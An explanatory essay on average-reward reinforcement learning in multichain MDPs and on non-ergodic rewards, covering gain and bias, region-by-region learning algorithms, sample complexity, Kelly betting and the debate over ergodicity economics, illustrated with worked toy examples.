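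If $f(Q)$ is the machine operator's estimate for gentle use, that estimate ends up at 0.83, which is the gain. The operator's other estimates end up at 0.58 for hard use and −0.83 for a repair.

Researchers have since proved that the method also converges in weakly communicating MDPs, provided that every state–action pair keeps getting a steady share of the updates. In a communicating MDP, an agent that picks its actions at random meets this condition in one uninterrupted run, and it learns the best gain even though it isn't achieving it. The agent stops updating states like the porch after it has left them, but it no longer needs them. Learning can take a very long time, as the regret bounds for UCRL2 and its successors showed.

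### The argument that discounting is futile

In the 2018 edition of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto went further and argued that discounting is futile in problems without episodes. They had in mind agents that can't store a separate estimate for every state. Such an agent may have to do worse in some states to do better in others, so there may be no policy that is best everywhere, and ranking policies takes a single score. A natural score weights the discounted value $v_\pi(s)$ of each state by $\mu_\pi(s)$, the long-run share of time that the policy spends there:

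$$J(\pi) = \sum_s \mu_\pi(s)\,v_\pi(s)$$

The discounted value of a state is its expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Substituting this gives

$$J(\pi) = \sum_s \mu_\pi(s)\,r_\pi(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Big[\sum_s \mu_\pi(s)\,P_\pi(s' \mid s)\Big] v_\pi(s')$$

The first sum is the gain $g_\pi$. The expression in brackets is the share of time spent in $s'$ one step later. Because long-run shares don't change from one step to the next, it equals $\mu_\pi(s')$. That leaves $J(\pi) = g_\pi + \gamma J(\pi)$, and therefore

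$$J(\pi) = \frac{g_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

Changing the discount factor multiplies every policy's score by the same number, so it can't affect the ranking. With $\gamma = 0.9$, gentle use of the machine scores 8.33 and hard use scores 6.67. With $\gamma = 0.99$, both scores are ten times as large.

Sutton and Barto's result is about the weighted score, so the discount factor can still affect behaviour when an agent maximises discounted value separately in each state. Such an agent can be short-sighted if $\gamma$ is small, even where every state recurs.

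The argument also relies on each policy having a single *stationary distribution*, meaning a set of shares that stays the same from one step to the next. At the fork, a policy has many, because spending all the time in A, all of it in B, or any mixture of the two is stationary. The start state, where the agent makes its only permanent decision, has a share of zero in all of them because the agent spends only one step there.

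If we look at the value from the start state instead, the discount factor can change which exit is better. Suppose the exit to B came with a one-off reward of 80. The exit to A would then be worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and the exit to B $80 + 0.2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ these come to 9 and 81.8, so the agent goes to B and gets 0.2 per step from then on. With $\gamma = 0.999$ they come to 999 and 279.8, so it goes to A.

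### Two equations for the fork

The single optimality equation has no solution at the fork. Inside A it requires $g^* = 1$, and inside B it requires $g^* = 0.2$. In a multichain MDP, the gain has to depend on the state, and there are two nested equations. The *gain equation* is

$$g(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,g(s')$$

and the *bias equation* is

$$g(s) + h(s) = \max_{a \in A_*(s)}\Big[r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s')\Big]$$

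where $A_*(s)$ contains only the actions that attain the maximum in the gain equation. An agent first rules out every action that lowers the gain it can still reach, then chooses among the rest by reward and relative value.

In the fork example, the gain $g$ is 1 throughout A and 0.2 throughout B. The gain equation gives the start state a gain of $\max(1,\,0.2) = 1$, which only the exit to A attains. The bias equation then becomes $1 + h(\text{start}) = 0 + h(\text{A})$, so $h(\text{start}) = h(\text{A}) - 1$. The bias is 1 lower at the start because the agent earns 0 on the step to A instead of the average reward of 1.

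The bias is zero throughout A and B because the reward at every step equals the region's gain. Without the restriction to $A_*(s)$, the two exits would therefore look equally good. In a weakly communicating MDP, the optimal gain is the same in every state, so every action satisfies the gain equation and only the bias equation remains.

A planner who knows the rewards and transitions can therefore solve the fork with a short calculation. But the gain no longer describes the average reward a particular agent receives. In a unichain MDP, the average reward of a single run converges to the policy's gain with probability 1. At the fork, a policy that picks an exit by coin flip has a gain of 0.6, but the average reward of each run converges to either 1 or 0.2.

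### High averages and good luck

This is why Elelimy and colleagues object to judging agents by average reward: a high average may only reflect a lucky region.

Suppose region A also had some idle states that give a reward of only 0.5 per step. One agent enters A by coin flip, never learns to avoid the idle states, and averages 0.5. Another enters B and averages 0.2, the most possible there. Average reward ranks the first agent higher, even though it gets only half the reward it could get in A. Observing both agents for longer makes the averages more precise but doesn't change the ranking. Averaging over many lives would cancel out the luck of the coin flip, but that requires the resets that average reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

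The objection is stronger when the agent could not have known which exit was better. If a sign marked the better exit and the agent read it, a fair evaluation should give the agent some credit for reaching A. The bare fork has no sign, so the choice of exit is not evidence of the agent's ability. The objection does not apply to average reward as a goal for planning, because someone who knows both regions should prefer A.

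Luck causes a similar problem for safety limits. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) studies agents that must maximise one average while keeping another, such as a measure of safety, at or above a set level. An agent may pick one of several fixed policies at random at the start and then follow it forever. Suppose every step in B has a safety score of 1, every step in A has a score of 0, and the required average is 0.5. The best permitted choice at the fork is a coin flip, which has an expected reward of 0.6 and an expected safety score of exactly 0.5, enough to satisfy even the strict version of the constraint. But half the time, the agent is unsafe at every step after the first. That may be acceptable for a large fleet in which only the total matters, but it is hard to see why anyone would accept it for a single agent.

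### Losses that the gain ignores

Average reward has a second defect, which doesn't depend on chance. Any finite loss shrinks to zero when it is divided by an ever larger number of steps. In an example from Yu and Heidt, an agent can stay in state $x$ forever for a reward of 0, or move to state $z$ for a reward of $\rho$ and get 0 from then on. Both choices have a gain of 0 whether $\rho$ is 1, −1 or −1,000,000.

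In another of their examples, the agent has to cross a region to reach an exit, and then receives a reward of 1 per step. The direct route gives a reward of $-K$, while a detour one step longer gives 2. Both routes have an average reward of 1, however large $K$ is.

The bias distinguishes these cases because it adds up the rewards that the gain averages away. A policy is *bias-optimal* if it has the highest bias from every state among the policies with the best gain. Moving to $z$ has a bias of $\rho$ and staying has a bias of 0, so a bias-optimal agent moves if $\rho$ is positive and stays if it is negative.

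A formula for the discounted value shows how gain and bias fit together:

$$v_\gamma(s) = \frac{g(s)}{1-\gamma} + h(s) + \text{terms that vanish as } \gamma \to 1$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the gain term dominates, and the bias matters only between policies with equal gain. A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it maximises discounted value from every state for all discount factors above some threshold below 1. Zurek and Chen note that every finite MDP has such a policy. It is always bias-optimal, and Blackwell optimality can also distinguish between policies with the same gain and bias. For example, a single reward of 1 gives the same gain and bias whether it arrives now or on the next step, but with any discounting it is worth more now.

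These refinements still don't let a finite loss outweigh a difference in gain. In the fork with a reward of 80 for going to B, an agent in A catches up after 100 steps there, because it receives 0.8 more reward per step than an agent in B. Gain-optimal, bias-optimal and Blackwell-optimal policies all go to A, so an agent that will be switched off after 50 steps should follow none of them. If the reward for going to B were 80 million, all three would still go to A, although catching up would take 100 million steps. An agent can't tell whether its life is long enough for these criteria to make sense until it knows roughly how much reward it would get in each region.

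### Solving a multichain MDP region by region

Until recently, almost no learning algorithms addressed multichain average-reward problems directly. Yu and Heidt developed what they believe are the first to do so without a model of the transition probabilities or a reduction to a discounted problem. Their basic algorithm has four phases.

Suppose a robot can earn a reward of 0.5 per step in a workshop. A hatch in the workshop leads to a warehouse with probability 0.6 and to a pit with probability 0.4. The robot can earn 1 per step in the warehouse and earns 0 in the pit. Once it enters either one, it can't leave.

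**Phase 1: divide the states into regions.** The algorithm uses a procedure known as *Bather's decomposition*:

1. Find every region that the agent can't leave whatever it does, and within which it can get from any state to any other. Here these are the warehouse and the pit.
2. Set aside the states from which every policy ends up in one of those regions. Here that is the chute.
3. Among the states that are left, forbid every action that could lead out, then start again from step 1. With the hatch forbidden, the workshop becomes a region too.

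Every recurrent class of every policy lies inside exactly one of these regions, and each region has a policy that keeps visiting all of its states. The procedure therefore finds every region where the agent could settle. It needs the *transition graph*, which lists the states that can follow each action in each state, but it doesn't use rewards or probabilities.

In phase 2, RVI Q-learning estimates the best gain within each region. It runs separately in each one, using only actions that are certain to stay inside. Because each region is communicating, the single optimality equation is enough. The estimates approach 0.5 for the workshop, 1 for the warehouse and 0 for the pit.

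**Phase 3** finds where the agent should stop. The algorithm treats each region as a single state. The agent can stop there, which gives a reward equal to the region's best gain and ends the problem, or leave through an exit, which gives no reward. Ordinary Q-learning without discounting solves this smaller problem. The total reward is finite because every policy eventually stops. Stopping in the workshop is worth 0.5, while leaving through the hatch is worth $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.6$, so the robot should leave. The values found in this phase are the optimal gains from the gain equation.

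**Phase 4** assembles the policy. In regions where stopping is best, the agent follows the policy from phase 2. In other regions, it goes to the chosen exit and takes it. In states such as the chute, it takes the action with the highest value from phase 3.

Phases 2 to 4 run at the same time and use each other's latest estimates. With probability 1, the estimated gains converge to the true ones, and after some finite time the policy has the best possible gain from every state. However, the algorithm can't detect when it has reached that point. It also ignores losses on the way to an exit, so it can take the route that loses $K$.

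Two more algorithms address those losses. One extends the relative values from the regions to the rest of the MDP. The other estimates the bias by subtracting the gain from every reward and then learning discounted values with $\gamma$ close to 1. In the warehouse, the subtraction changes a discounted value with $\gamma = 0.999$ from 1,000 to 0. Without it, the value would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

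Yu and Heidt tested all three on 100 randomly generated MDPs with between 20 and 147 states. In 77 of them, the best achievable gain depended on the starting state. The basic algorithm reached the best gain from about 96% of states, but its policies collected far less reward before settling than those of the other two. The algorithm that estimates the bias nearly matched it on gain and lost much less reward before settling. These results are preliminary, and the MDPs were generated with the layered structure that the decomposition is meant to find.

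The method also needs data from every state–action pair. In the experiments, the program updated each pair once per round, in a fixed order, so no agent had to travel between regions. A robot learning from a single trajectory could learn the workshop's gain. If it then took the chute, it would learn about either the warehouse or the pit, but not both, and one trip down the chute isn't enough to estimate a probability of 0.6. The convergence proof requires every pair to be updated infinitely often, so it doesn't cover such a robot. For this reason, Yu and Heidt allow for data from several trajectories or agents.

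Requiring knowledge of the transition graph is also a problem. Yu and Heidt consider this requirement reasonable in a simulator, where a programmer can often list the possible next states from the code. They also suggest that an agent could in principle learn the graph by exploring persistently. But the workshop robot would then have to go down the chute to find out whether there is a way back up.

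Even with perfect information, a robot maximizing average reward should take the chute because 0.6 is more than 0.5, but four in ten robots that do so will stay in the pit and earn nothing forever. The gain equation averages over all the robots, and no individual robot earns that average.

### Policy gradients and permanent choices

*Policy gradient* methods adjust action probabilities step by step in the direction that raises the gain fastest. The established formula for average reward assumes a unichain MDP and weights each state by the long-run share of time spent there. At the fork, the start state has a share of zero, so the formula gives a slope of zero for the only choice that matters.

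Lee and Ryu proved a version for multichain MDPs. With $\theta$ standing for the adjustable parameters of the policy, it is

$$\nabla_\theta g = \sum_{s\ \text{recurrent}} d(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) \;+ \sum_{s\ \text{transient}} \delta(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)\,K(s,a)$$

In the sum over recurrent states, $d(s)$ is the long-run share of time the agent spends in state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the relative value of action $a$ in that state. In the sum over transient states, $\delta(s)$ is the expected number of visits to $s$, and $K(s,a)$ is the expected gain after taking action $a$ there. In a unichain MDP no action changes the gain, so the transient sum is zero and the older formula remains.

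Suppose the agent at the fork takes the exit to A with probability $p$. That exit leads to a gain of 1, and the other leads to a gain of 0.2. Because the agent visits the start state once, the slope of the gain with respect to $p$ is $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, which matches the formula for the gain, $0.2 + 0.8p$. An algorithm that follows this slope will raise $p$, as it should, but it must first know or estimate the gain from each exit. Lee and Ryu do this with either full knowledge of the MDP or a simulator.

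Their guarantee also covers only policies that give every action a positive probability, because the gain can jump when a probability reaches zero. This restriction matters a lot for traps. The algorithm keeps all probabilities above a small floor and is nearly optimal among policies of this kind. At the fork, the floor lowers the achievable gain only slightly, to 0.992 with a floor of 0.01.

In the ring with the trapdoor and cellar, using the trapdoor even very rarely lowers the gain from 1 to 0. Every policy that the guarantee covers sometimes uses it, so a policy can be "optimal with respect to positive policies" and still do no better than the worst policy.

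Lee and Ryu point out that deep reinforcement learning usually has the same restriction, because the final layer of the network typically converts scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero. In practice, the restriction may do less harm than the theory suggests. A robot that uses the trapdoor on one visit in a billion will probably work productively for a long time first, although its gain is still 0.

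### What a simulator supplies

The sharpest results on multichain problems concern the number of samples an algorithm needs from a generative model, a simulator that returns a next state for any requested state and action. In their 2024 paper, Zurek and Chen determined this number, up to logarithmic factors, for both weakly communicating and general MDPs. In the general case, it depends on the bias span $H$ and a new quantity $B$, the *transient time*. Wei and colleagues define $B$ as a bound on the expected time an agent takes to reach a recurrent state under any deterministic policy.

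A small example shows why the span alone isn't enough. Suppose an agent waits in a state with a reward of 0.6 per step, and at each step it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving permanently for a region where the reward is always 1 or one where it is always 0. One action sends 60% of departures to the better region, and another sends only 50%. Under the better action, the reward at each step equals the gain that the agent can expect from there on, so the bias is zero everywhere and $H = 0$. But telling 60% from 50% takes on the order of 100 departures, and only 1 in 1,000 samples includes a departure. The algorithm therefore needs around 100,000 samples of each action, which is $B/\varepsilon^2$ for $B = 1{,}000$ and an accuracy of $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

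The table compares this work with the simpler Q-learning method from *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*. The last column uses 100 states, 4 actions, $H = 10$, $B = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignores constants and logarithms.

| Task | Source | Samples | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a policy, weakly communicating | Zurek and Chen | $SAH/\varepsilon^2$ | 400,000 |
| Find a policy, general case | Zurek and Chen | $SA(B+H)/\varepsilon^2$ | 40 million |
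| Estimate the best gain by Q-learning, weakly communicating | *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* | $SAH^3/\varepsilon^3$ | 400 million |
| Find a policy by Q-learning, weakly communicating | *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* | $SAH^5/\varepsilon^5$ | 4 trillion |

All of these methods internally solve a discounted problem with $\gamma$ close enough to 1 that its solution is also good for average reward. So even if discounting is futile as an objective, it is still useful for computation.

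Choosing $\gamma$ is difficult because the right value depends on $H$, which the agent doesn't know. Zurek and Chen (2025) solved this for weakly communicating MDPs. With $n$ samples of each state–action pair, their algorithm tries planning horizons between $\sqrt n$ and $n$ steps, doubling each time. With 10,000 samples per pair, it tries only seven horizons. For each horizon, it computes a policy and a lower bound on that policy's gain, then keeps the policy with the highest bound. The bound also serves as a certificate of how well the chosen policy will do, which Yu and Heidt's algorithm can't provide.

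Zurek and Chen (2025) and Wei and colleagues both assume that the algorithm is given the rewards at the start and has to learn only the transitions. Zurek and Chen justify this by saying that rewards are relatively easy to estimate, which is true with a simulator. At the fork, however, the assumption gives the agent the answer, because the transitions are simple and the agent needs to learn only the rewards for A and B.

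A group of agents could find this out without a simulator. If ten agents each pick an exit by coin flip and share what they see, the chance that they all choose the same one is 1 in 512. Otherwise, the group learns the average reward in both regions and can use the gain equation to determine that the exit to A is better. Agents that arrive later can use the result, but those already in B would learn that they had chosen wrongly and could do nothing about it. A lone agent can state the optimality equations for the fork and knows how to solve them, but it needs the average reward of both regions and can observe only the one it enters.

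## When the average over many runs differs from the experience of one

A workshop robot that maximises its gain takes the chute because this raises the average over many robots, even though no single robot earns that average. Baumann and colleagues (2026) study such gaps between a group's average and an individual's experience. They apply the word "ergodic" to a sequence of rewards rather than to an MDP, and the two properties are easy to confuse.

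### Ergodic rewards and ergodic MDPs

Suppose many copies of an agent follow the same policy. The *ensemble average* at step $t$ is the mean reward of all the copies at that step. The *time average* is the mean reward of a single copy over an ever longer run. The rewards are *ergodic* if, with probability 1, the two agree for every step and every copy:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t] = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} r_k$$

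They are *asymptotically ergodic* if the ensemble average only has to approach the time average as $t$ grows.

If the machine that breaks down starts in working order and its operator uses it gently, the expected reward is 1 at the first step, while the time average is 5/6. The rewards are therefore not ergodic in the strict sense, but they are asymptotically ergodic, because the expected reward falls towards 5/6.

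Baumann and colleagues prove two results for finite MDPs with fixed transition probabilities. If a policy's chain is aperiodic and connects all states, the rewards are ergodic as long as the starting state is drawn from the long-run distribution. If the chain is aperiodic and has one recurrent class, the rewards are asymptotically ergodic from any start. Asymptotic ergodicity can fail without aperiodicity. For example, a process that alternates between rewards of 1 and 0 has a time average of ½, but its expected reward from a known start keeps alternating between 1 and 0.

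If an agent flips a coin at the fork, its rewards are not even asymptotically ergodic, because no single run averages the expected 0.6. The rewards are asymptotically ergodic if the agent always takes the exit to A. Whether rewards are ergodic therefore depends on the policy and the starting point, not just on the MDP.

*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples that are supposed to show that neither property implies the other. In the first, which works, the agent stays forever in its starting state and receives 1 at every step. The MDP isn't ergodic because the agent never reaches the other states, but both averages are 1.

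The second seems to be mistaken. An agent moves at random between two states, one with a reward of +1 and one with a reward of −1. The paper argues that the rewards aren't ergodic because the variance of their total grows without limit. But the definition divides the total by $T$, and the variance of the resulting average is $1/T$, which goes to 0 as $T$ grows. The time average therefore converges to 0, which is also the expected reward at every step, so these rewards are ergodic, as the 2026 theorem implies.

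So in a finite ergodic MDP, the two averages of a fixed policy can differ only because of the agent's starting state or because the chain is periodic. A more serious gap requires several recurrent classes, as in the fork example, or something outside the model, such as rewards that depend on how much the agent has already earned.

### A bet that grows on average and ruins almost everyone

The standard example of such rewards is a betting game. An agent starts with 100 and stakes all its wealth on a fair coin each round. Heads adds 50% to its wealth and tails takes away 40%. The reward in each round is the change in wealth.

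After two rounds the agent has 225, 90, 90 or 36, each with probability ¼. The mean is 110.25, but three of the four outcomes are losses. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But in a long run about half the tosses are tails, so two rounds typically multiply wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, which is a loss of about 5% per round ($\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.949$).

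| Rounds | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.52 | about 1 in 7 |
| 1,000 | $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-21}$ | about 1 in 7,000 |

The mean is accurate, but it comes almost entirely from a few extremely lucky runs. As the game goes on, such runs become rarer and their winnings grow larger.

If we make wealth part of the state, the game becomes an MDP with infinitely many states and no long-run distribution of wealth, so the theorems for finite MDPs don't apply. Unlike in the fork, nothing in the game is strictly permanent, because the agent can change its stake at any time and any amount of wealth can grow back.

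Suppose the agent stakes only a fraction $F$ of its wealth in each round. Heads then multiplies its wealth by $1+0.5F$ and tails by $1-0.4F$. The long-run growth rate of a single run is the average logarithm of these factors:

$$g(F) = \tfrac12\ln(1+0.5F) + \tfrac12\ln(1-0.4F) = \tfrac12 \ln\!\big(1 + 0.1F - 0.2F^2\big)$$

The expression in the last brackets is largest where $0.1 - 0.4F = 0$, so the best stake is 25%. Typical wealth then grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.0125}$ a round, or about 0.6%. This rule for choosing a stake is the *Kelly criterion*, which the engineer John Kelly published in 1956. Typical growth is zero at a stake of 50% and negative above that.

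Staking 25% of wealth each round instead of all of it lowers the growth of expected wealth from 5% to 1.25% a round, but raises median wealth after 1,000 rounds from practically nothing to about 50,000. Even at the best stake, an agent whose wealth has fallen to 0.52 needs around 850 rounds of typical growth to get back to 100.

### What a standard algorithm learns

An algorithm that learns from samples might avoid the full stake by accident, since it rarely samples the lucky runs. To test this, Baumann and colleagues trained PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, for 100,000 episodes to choose the stake. They then ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each, and repeated the experiment with two other definitions of the reward.

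| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

With the ordinary reward, PPO's policy was slightly less risky than the one that maximizes expected value. Its median result was about what a constant stake of 69% would give, and a stake that large still ruins most agents.

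The ordinary reward also produced the lowest mean, although it is meant to maximise the mean. A hundred runs contain too few lucky ones to show the true mean. When Baumann and colleagues ran the same policy a million times, its mean rose to about 48,000. Results varied between training runs, and the agent trained with the logarithm sometimes learned not to bet at all.

Switching to average reward, the long-run criterion of the preceding section, doesn't solve the problem, because it takes the expectation before it lets time go to infinity. With a full stake, the expected reward per round over $T$ rounds is

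$$\frac{100\,(1.05^T - 1)}{T}$$

This is higher than for any smaller stake, whatever $T$ is. In the limit it is infinite for every positive stake, so the best stake has the same gain as one that ruins almost everyone. The order of the two operations matters in the betting game, but not in a finite MDP where the policy has one recurrent class.

### The delivery robot

The 2026 paper opens with a more familiar case, a robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The safe route takes 20 steps, so a delivery brings in 80 points. The direct route takes 10 steps and brings in 90, but it leads through a crowd, and on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The direct route still averages about 89 points per trip, more than the safe route, but a robot that always takes it will almost surely end up destroyed. Baumann and colleagues use this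 example to show that short-term averages can mislead.

That is correct, but the expectation isn't what goes wrong. A robot that always takes the direct route has an expected lifetime total of

$$90 \times (0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + \dots) = 8{,}910$$

The safe route earns 4 points per step for as long as the robot runs. After about 1,900 steps, both routes have an expected total of roughly 7,600, and from then on the safe route's expected total is higher. A designer who multiplied the average per trip by the number of planned trips would miss this, because a destroyed robot makes no further trips.

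Comparing the routes by median instead of mean gives nearly the same result. The median robot on the direct route is destroyed on its 69th trip, with 6,120 points, and a robot on the safe route passes that total after about 1,540 steps. So the choice between mean and median changes which route is better only for lifetimes between roughly 1,540 and 1,900 steps. In the betting game, the gap between the mean and the median keeps growing over time.

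Average reward also handles this case correctly, since the direct route has a gain of 0 and the safe route a gain of 4. The direct route's rewards are asymptotically ergodic under the 2026 theorem because the policy has a single recurrent class, in which the robot is destroyed. The ensemble average and the time average both end up at zero.

A short horizon leads to the wrong route. A robot that always uses the same route and discounts future rewards prefers the direct route unless its discount factor is above about 0.9992, and a common choice is 0.99. A robot that can switch routes and maximises its expected total reward over a known, long lifetime uses the safe route until about 800 steps before the end. It then switches to the direct route because it has so little future reward left to lose that the risk is worth taking.

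### Learning a transformation of the reward

Researchers have proposed three remedies for problems like the betting game. The first rewards the agent for changes in some function $h$ of its accumulated return $R$ instead of changes in $R$ itself. The function, called an *ergodicity transformation*, is chosen to make these changes follow the same distribution at every step, whatever the agent has already earned. Their expected value then equals their time average, so an ordinary algorithm that maximises expected reward also maximises long-run growth.

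In the betting game the logarithm has this property. With a constant stake, a toss changes the logarithm of wealth by $\ln(1+0.5F)$ or $\ln(1-0.4F)$, regardless of how rich the agent is. When nobody knows the rules of the game, Baumann and colleagues estimate a transformation from data:

1. The agent plays and records its return after every step.
2. A smooth curve through the squared changes shows how strongly the size of the next change depends on the current return $u$. Call this curve $v(u)$.
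3. The transformation adds up $1/\sqrt{v(u)}$ over all returns up to the current one: $h(R) = \int^R du/\sqrt{v(u)}$.

With a full stake, the average squared change is $0.205u^2$. Its square root is proportional to $u$, and the integral of $1/u$ is the logarithm, so the method gives the right function even when the rules are unknown.

The same reasoning explains why a popular method from risk-sensitive reinforcement learning fails here. The method applies an exponential function to the return, which suits processes where progress slows over time, as when a robot arm approaches a target in smaller and smaller movements. In the betting game, the cautious version always learned to stake nothing, and the risk-seeking version produced numbers too large for the computer to represent.

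Baumann and colleagues also tested the learned transformation on two simulated control tasks, changing the robot's dimensions after training to see whether the policy still worked. In *reacher*, an arm has to bring its tip to a target, and only the agent trained with the transformation coped with a longer arm. In *cart-pole*, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, the transformation helped slightly. Cart-pole gives a reward of 1 for every step, so the changes in reward are already equal in size. The small improvement therefore probably didn't come from correcting for compounding rewards.

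The method's transformation depends only on the return, not on the agent's state. The method also needs a complete record of returns before it can improve the policy, and collecting that record is dangerous for an agent that cannot restart. In the betting game, the experimenters could restart with 100 after collecting the record. They collected it by staking everything in every round, and twenty such rounds typically reduce 100 to 35.

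### Adding a growth term

The second remedy leaves the rewards alone and adds a term to the objective. Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, maximise

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \lambda\,G$$

where $G$ is the growth rate of a single run and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets its weight. If wealth grows by compounding, the geometric mean of its growth factors gives $G$. But geometric means involve roots, which cause trouble when rewards are negative, and a ratio of two negative totals can look like growth. So Sheng and Baumann add up the rewards over a window of $N$ steps and take the $N$-th root of the size of that sum, keeping its sign.

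This is no longer a growth rate, because with a window of two steps, a gain of 16 counts as 4 whether the agent started with 100 or a million. The root still shrinks large sums more than small ones, so a rare jackpot counts for less. If the agent stakes everything in the betting game, the expected two-round gain is 10.25, but the roots of the four possible gains and losses average about −0.8. The two-step estimate is highest at a constant stake of about 32%, not far from the optimal 25%. According to the 2026 paper, an agent trained with $\lambda = 1$ learns a winning strategy.

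In a simulated moon landing, every positive value of $\lambda$ gave better results than ordinary Q-learning with the same window, and in cart-pole most values did. The mean reward rose along with the median, so part of the benefit may come from easier learning rather than from a better objective. The method works only with a finite set of actions and requires tuning both $\lambda$ and $N$. Its theory also assumes that every state remains reachable from every other, so it offers no guarantee for an agent that can make a permanent mistake.

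### Training on repeated bets

In *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026) let the agent make several bets in a row in each training episode instead of one, so that gains and losses compound before it learns from them. They leave the reward and the objective unchanged.

In the first experiment, a safe action multiplies wealth by 1.2. A risky action halves it with probability $p$ and otherwise doubles it. An agent that maximises expected wealth should switch to the safe action once $p$ exceeds 0.53, whereas one that maximises growth should switch at 0.37. Agents trained on single bets switched near 0.53. With repeated bets, the switching point moved towards 0.37.

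In the second experiment, agents chose how much to invest in an asset that either triples or loses 80%. If both outcomes are equally likely, expected wealth is highest when the agent invests everything, while the Kelly criterion gives 37.5% of its wealth. Agents trained on one round at a time came close to all-or-nothing investment. As the number of rounds per episode rose to 20, agents' choices came to match the Kelly criterion closely.

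It is puzzling that this works, because the reward in the investment experiment is still final wealth minus initial wealth. If the agent invests a fraction $f$ of its wealth in each of $M$ rounds at even odds, its expected final wealth is its initial wealth times $(1+0.6f)^M$. Investing everything maximises this for any number of rounds, so repetition doesn't change which strategy is optimal for this reward.

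The change is in the evidence the agent sees. With 20 rounds and a full investment, about 87% of expected final wealth comes from runs with at least 18 wins, and only 1 run in 5,000 has that many. Over 100,000 episodes, the agent would see about 20 such runs among a great many losses. Verbruggen and colleagues attribute the effect to typical outcomes dominating the agent's experience. If so, the method succeeds because the agent estimates the expectation badly. With enough data or a more accurate estimate, the agent should go back to investing everything.

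The three remedies have been tested only on simple simulated tasks. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 paper that researchers also lack a principled way to measure how non-ergodic the rewards in standard benchmarks are. Without one, it is hard to tell whether an improvement on these benchmarks has anything to do with ergodicity.

### The dispute over ergodicity economics

The idea behind these remedies comes from *ergodicity economics*, a research programme led by Ole Peters of the London Mathematical Laboratory. Peters argues that economic theory went wrong by averaging over outcomes that no individual lives through, and that people facing compounding gains and losses should maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time. He derives the logarithm from how wealth changes rather than from anyone's attitude to risk. Baumann and colleagues, including Peters, consider this an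 advantage for machines, which have no psychology to appeal to.

Many economists reply that *expected utility theory* already included the logarithm. The theory assigns a utility $u(x)$ to every amount of wealth $x$ and recommends the option with the highest expected utility. An agent with $u(x) = \ln x$ averages over possible outcomes and still stakes 25% in the betting game, as Peters recommends.

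Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories on a standard investment problem. A stock fund has an expected return of $\mu$ and a volatility of $\sigma$, and a safe asset returns $r$. Maximising growth means putting a share of $(\mu-r)/\sigma^2$ into stocks. For a common family of utility functions, expected utility theory recommends

$$\frac{\mu-r}{\eta\,\sigma^2}$$

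where $\eta$ measures the investor's aversion to risk. The answers agree when $\eta = 1$, which is logarithmic utility. With returns of 7% and 2% and a volatility of 20%, the growth rule tells everyone to invest 125% of their wealth in stocks, using borrowed money. An investor with $\eta = 3$ would invest 42%. To an expected utility theorist, both investors can be rational.

Toda's harsher criticism is that ergodicity economics makes too few testable predictions to count as science. For example, it does not cover a person who must also decide how much to spend in youth, middle age and retirement. This criticism goes too far, since Toda concedes that the investment rule is testable in principle.

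*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) tested a related prediction by having people choose between gambles that either added to their wealth or multiplied it. If they maximise growth over time, they should have a risk aversion of 0 for the first kind and 1 for the second. Their estimated risk aversion rose to 1.15 when the gambles became multiplicative. A model in which people adapt to the type of gamble predicted their choices better than one in which risk aversion stays the same.

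Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) offer another explanation in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*. The participants made 312 choices, but only ten, drawn at random, affected their payment, which was capped at about \$560. The gambles were therefore not truly multiplicative. Multiplication is also harder to judge than addition, and people tend to avoid gambles they find hard to judge.

Doctor and colleagues also deny that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity, because the theory applies to a single decision by a single person, and averaging over possible outcomes doesn't require anyone to receive that average. They give an example in which maximising the average growth rate looks absurd. A person with \$10,000 must choose between two three-round processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving a fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 each round with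 probability 0.9999, and otherwise multiplies it by $10^{-200{,}000}$. B almost certainly leaves \$10 million, but A has the higher average growth rate because B's rare disaster is so extreme.

The example is an effective argument against always ranking processes by their growth rates, especially over a few rounds. It is equally effective against logarithmic utility, which gives the same ranking. An expected utility theorist can avoid the conclusion by choosing a different utility function, such as one with a lower limit, but Peters objects to this freedom of choice.

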